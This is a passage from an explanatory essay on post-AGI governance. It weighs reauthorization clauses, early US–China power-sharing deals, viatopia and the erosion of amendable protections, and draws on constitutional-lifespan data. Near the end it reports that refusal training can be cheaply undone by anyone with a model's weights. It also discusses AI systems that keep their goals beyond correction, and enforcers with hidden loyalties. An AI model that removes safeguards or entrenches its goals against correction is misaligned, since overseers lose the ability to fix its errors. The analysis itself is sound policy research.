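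MacAskill doesn't put much weight on any of this. He and Hadshar call their conclusions "weakly held" and say they are not judging what would be best all things considered. In the treaty proposal, he lists five aims in rough order of importance. Avoiding the lock-in of major decisions comes last, after political feasibility, a temporary monopoly on AGI, keeping any one country from controlling superintelligence, and benefits for non-members. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026), which collects these notes, presents most of them as work in progress on research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue.

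### Deals that can't wait

Keeping decisions open also has a drawback. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some good deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can't buy fire insurance for a house that has already burned down.

His main case is a deal between the United States and China. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Moorhouse assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth

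½ log(10,000) + ½ log(1) = log(100)

or the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000, which is fifty times as much. Once it is clear who is winning, though, the winner has no reason to sign.

Moorhouse guesses that power-sharing deals like this are the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the least tractable. He mentions that an expiry date would make them more modest. It could also defeat their purpose, because a country that had pulled ahead by the renewal date could let the deal lapse. Power-sharing looks like an exception to MacAskill's general advice, or at least a case where a 20-year term could be worse than no time limit.

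The short version of the paper, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, includes safeguards for early agreements in general, such as a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and a power to void deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. The power to void deals allows less revision than a reauthorization clause, because a party who merely came to regret a deal would still have to honour it.

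### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill wants to reach a situation he calls *viatopia*, an intermediate stage from which people could steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what it looks like. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep their options open. In Forethought's essay on the subject, he contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees a lot of merit in protopianism, but thinks it can't help people choose between, say, accelerating AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for thought.

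The *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have previously promoted, is one version of viatopia. In it, a society safe from catastrophe takes the time to debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. Other versions of viatopia might look quite different.

The essay's provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes preserving a wide range of possible futures, which reauthorization clauses would help do. It also includes enough stability to keep the arrangement from being easily overturned. Other items concern the quality of thinking, such as people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Without these, a society could renew or rewrite its laws every 20 years without improving them.

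### Would an open society reflect well?

MacAskill argued that concentrated power is dangerous partly because moral progress depends on people arguing with each other and defending their views in public. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied in a comment on MacAskill's summary of the fifth essay that AI persuasion would probably replace human debate anyway. He accepted that decentralisation and competition have been better for moral progress in the past. But he worried that a decentralised, competitive world might now derail philosophy more easily, while a sufficiently wise ruler could deliberately create new ways of making progress.

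Dai raises similar problems with the viatopia list. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks the vast majority of people lack the raw ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that moral views are largely a way of competing for status. He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or coding, where training can rely on feedback that is quick and easy to get. Such systems might become very good at making bad arguments convincing. He thinks solving these problems would require a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how to reason about philosophical questions.

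If Dai is right, the earlier calculation could favor the permanent rule. If AI persuasion left a future review with only a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, the open rule would have an expected value of 0.37, compared with 0.55 for the permanent one. Dai wants to pause AI development now, partly to work on making AI competent at philosophy, and he doesn't conclude that rules should be permanent.

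Another forum user replied to Dai's case for an immediate pause by arguing that a pause would do more good, plausibly ten times more, once AI could massively speed up progress on these problems. Dai answered that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make later ones more useful. A different commenter suggested leaving philosophy to AI systems, arguing that today's Claude already reasons about it better than the general public. Dai responded that AI systems might give very different answers to different people.

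MacAskill's fifth essay proposes building AI tools to improve human deliberation, and slowing the intelligence explosion to give people time to use them. Moorhouse later interviewed Dai for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, and their topics included whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. A reauthorization clause, as a piece of institutional design, can make people vote again but can't improve their reasoning.

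## Could protections that can be amended be worn away?

Any procedure that lets people improve a rule also lets them weaken it. If a constitution protects free speech, a later majority could use its amendment clause to fix a drafting mistake or to delete the protection. MacAskill writes in the fourth Better Futures essay that not locking in your values "might seem morally reckless", since a fascist regime might one day take over. He adds that a fascist could have the same worry about communism or liberal democracy. He is explaining why people of any persuasion might try to entrench their values, not recommending it. Still, a liberal who leaves everything open to amendment does take the risk he describes.

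In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more favourable to entrenchment. They suggest that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later. They also expect many groups to agree that certain disasters, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation, should never happen even once. One bad amendment could allow such a disaster, and restoring the rule afterwards would come too late.

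This is the "lock-in paradox" of *What We Owe the Future*. In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill argues that if everyone takes a hands-off approach, cultural evolution will determine how the future goes, and the ideologies that bring the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals will suppress the rest. In another quoted passage, he compares international limits on any one country's population to antitrust law.

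Entrenchment may be hard to limit. In the fourth essay, MacAskill imagines the whole world first committing to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead "inexorably" to a much more thorough lock-in.

### Three ways to lose a protection

Suppose again that AI inspectors enforce an international ban on weapons made from engineered pathogens. The members could *amend* the ban, for example by exempting "defensive" research. They could let it *lapse* by failing to renew it. Or they could *reinterpret* it by deciding, without changing the text, that an organism designed from scratch isn't a pathogen.

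Presidential term limits show how amendment works in practice. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who pushed through amendments that lifted the limits on their terms. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced opposing legislatures, so they replaced the whole constitution instead of amending it, in 1993 and 1999, and the new texts extended the presidential term. Mexico, by contrast, had kept its one-term limit since 1917, which the paper attributes to its constitution's enormous legitimacy.

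AI enforcement might have changed the outcome. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution restrains a leader only if enough people resist a violation together, and each is tempted to keep quiet because resisting alone is futile. Military robots built to follow the old constitution wouldn't have this problem. If a president announced a new one, the army would still follow the old one. Anyone who wanted more power would then have to get the existing rules amended or reinterpreted, or let them lapse.

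MacAskill's four-step design blocks reinterpretation by storing an original copy of the enforcing AI. But a society that wanted to revise its rules would have to retrain or replace that original from time to time, and whoever did this could change what the rules mean in practice without any vote to change their wording. Present-day training offers little protection, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*).

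### Madison's reply to Jefferson

In February 1790, Madison warned of the danger of lapse in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply to Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after 19 years. Jefferson had pointed to the obstacles that keep a legislature from repealing a bad law, and Madison answered that they can also keep it from renewing a good one. If a legislature missed the deadline, he wrote, most property rights would become void, and "the most violent struggles" would follow between people who wanted the old arrangement back and people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest and most enterprising people.

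His objections to an expiring constitution were different. He feared that the country might be left without a government for a time, that regular revision would create factions, and that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. He also thought some obligations should outlast the people who took them on. A generation that borrows money to repel an invasion also protects its descendants, and 19 years might not be long enough to repay the debt.

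Madison preferred to treat silence as consent, so that a law stands until people object to it. He still wrote that he would be delighted to see Americans adopt Jefferson's principle as a curb on the burdens they impose on their successors, but he had little hope that they would.

His point about deadlines applies to the temporary laws on AI rights that MacAskill suggests. If the first law expired during a deadlock, AI systems would lose their protections without any legislature deciding to remove them. Drafters could avoid this by keeping the old terms in force during the talks, as happened at Intelsat, but that would encourage delay.

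### How long do constitutions last?

Elkins and colleagues tried to identify every new constitution that an independent state adopted between 1789 and 2006, and found 792. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and 19% lasted 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, the same as the term Jefferson proposed.

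They also used each constitution's formal amendment procedure, including how many bodies had to take part and what majority they needed, to estimate how easy it was to amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton similarly thought the best feature of Norway's constitution, which turned 200 that year, was how easy it is to change. They noted that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years.

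These figures measure the survival of a document, not of its protections. A constitution that drops its presidential term limit but stays in force still counts as surviving. Elkins and colleagues expect flexible constitutions to last longer partly because an ambitious president can amend them and so has less need to throw them out.

Amending a constitution seems to change it much less than replacing it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between the texts before and after a year of amendments, and of 0.53 between constitutions and their replacements. But amendments could still remove the most important feature while leaving nearly all the others unchanged.

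Later work has weakened the evidence for a link between amendment rules and how long constitutions survive. According to the review essay *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), Epstein and Martin severely criticised the methods behind the 2009 book, and Ginsburg and Melton themselves came to accept that existing measures of amendment difficulty correlate poorly with one another. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's "amendment culture", its general readiness to amend, predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. Researchers also disagree about whether rigid rules reduce the number of amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists several studies that found such an effect and several that found none.

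Even if the original result is right, it may not apply to AI-enforced rules. On this theory, rigid constitutions are short-lived because leaders who can't amend them get rid of them. If AI enforcers made that impossible, flexibility would no longer help a constitution survive. The remaining reason for flexibility would be MacAskill's, that people need to be able to correct mistakes.

### A break-even calculation

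An invented example shows how to weigh correction against erosion. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of being right as drafted, and people who reflect on it for longer would have an 80% chance of getting it right. A right rule is worth 1, and a wrong or eroded one is worth nothing. Making the rule permanent is then worth 0.6. Leaving it open is worth 0.8 multiplied by the chance that nobody erodes it, so revision wins as long as the risk of erosion is below 25%. In general, if *p* is the chance that the rule is right now and *q* the chance after reflection, the highest acceptable risk is

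1 − p/q

If a rule is 95% likely to be correct today and 97% likely to be correct after reflection, the limit is only about 2%. The last column of the table adds a 20% chance that a permanent rule fails, for instance because its enforcers malfunction.

| Chance of being right now | Chance after reflection | Highest acceptable erosion risk | Same, if permanent rules fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
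| 60% | 80% | 25% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% | 29% |
| 95% | 97% | 2% | 22% |

The third column supports entrenching well-founded protections and keeping uncertain rules temporary. A ban on torture might be entrenched, for example, while a formula for dividing up star systems might be temporary. But this advice depends heavily on entrenchment working, as the fourth column shows. If permanent rules often fail anyway, it could be reasonable to leave even a well-founded protection open to amendment.

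It is also hard to decide which rules are well founded. The drafters' own confidence is poor evidence, because people have felt certain about many rules that their descendants found appalling. If the drafters were 95% confident in a wrong rule, they would entrench it along with the right ones, so it would help to have people who disagree about most other things judge which rules are well founded.

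The risk of erosion also adds up. If a rule comes up for renewal every 20 years, and each vote carries a 1% risk of eroding it, the total risk passes 2% at the third renewal and 25% at the twenty-ninth, after 580 years. Over a million years, erosion at some point would be practically certain. But a later vote can often restore a protection that an earlier one removed, so the calculation should count only losses that nobody can reverse, such as when a majority removes a protection and then abolishes voting.

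### Guarantees that can't wait

The calculation assumes that people can adopt the same protection later, after they have reflected. Moorhouse's power-sharing deal between the United States and China can't be adopted later in this way, because it depends on neither side knowing which of them will dominate. In Forethought's paper on early deals, he calculates that both would prefer an even split to the gamble unless one side's chance of winning is above about 92%. On the same assumptions, a country with a 99% chance would demand at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units at stake.

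Moorhouse considers a compromise in which the first deal covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. He cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. This arguably made the treaty possible. An expiry date on a deal about AGI, however, would favour whichever country had pulled ahead. Both sides might also start racing for a better bargaining position as the date approached, and the original deal could unravel early.

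A reader of Forethought's summary doubted that the stronger country would honour such deals. Moorhouse is also unsure, though more hopeful than not. He suggests, among other things, that the countries jointly build a military controlled by AI systems that enforce the agreement. This would protect the weaker country only if the stronger one couldn't amend the AI systems' instructions on its own.

Patell and Guest explain what this kind of guarantee might need in order to last. They want the United States to be able to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. Since AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, each generation would also have to refuse to help build a new one that lacked the same guarantee.

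Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and would have a serious drawback. Many researchers think the ability to change an AI's goals is necessary to reduce the risk of accidents, and the mechanism would be designed to suppress that ability. If the first system had a subtly wrong idea of what counts as an attack, its successors could inherit the error and developers might be unable to fix it. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious principles.

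The Better Futures essays don't assume that a guarantee has to last forever. Rivals who expect to catch up might need it only until the balance of power changes. A long fixed term could therefore be enough for some protections, if neither side can end it early.

### Who controls the amendment procedure?

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a middle position, in which only a few "endorsed sources of change", such as voting or moral reflection, can alter an institution. AI systems would protect the vote but leave the result to the voters. Someone who wanted to remove a protection would have to win openly, rather than stage a coup or secretly retrain the inspectors. The design would not stop a majority from removing the protection.

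Voting is also much easier to verify than moral reflection. An AI can count votes, but to decide whether a change came from genuine reflection, it would have to judge the quality of people's reasoning, which would give it much of the power over amendments.

Voting still needs rules about who can vote and how the procedure can change. If two thirds of the members can amend everything, a temporary two-thirds majority can cancel all future votes. Drafters could require a larger majority for changes to the procedure, or two votes several years apart.

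*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* describes a similar system in Greece, where amendments go through two parliaments with a general election in between, and at least five years must pass between revisions. The election was meant to give the public more influence, but Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes, and amendments normally play no role. The United Kingdom has no entrenched written constitution, yet political self-restraint makes constitutional change difficult there. AI officials who simply carried out the most recent valid vote would not add any such restraint.

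This question already arises on a small scale with model specifications, sometimes called constitutions, in which AI companies set out how they intend their AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents and using institutional procedures to make it harder to remove. Without such procedures, a company can rewrite its AI's constitution and train the next model on the new version, and the people who relied on the old one have no vote on the change.

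Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that any central power strong enough to keep options open, whether by promoting a long reflection or by limiting competition between nations, might end up entrenching values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central regulator than under competition alone. He also sees less to gain from protecting deliberation, because he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

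The objection has little force against an expiry date on one country's law, which needs no world power to enforce it, but much more against a worldwide guarantee that people can always vote to change the rules. The enforcer would have to be able to defeat any group that tried to end the voting, and an institution that strong could end the voting itself if its builders made a mistake or gave it a hidden loyalty. Kill switches like those in MacAskill's draft AGI treaty would make a takeover harder, but in an enforcement system they could also let one member shut down protection of a right it dislikes.
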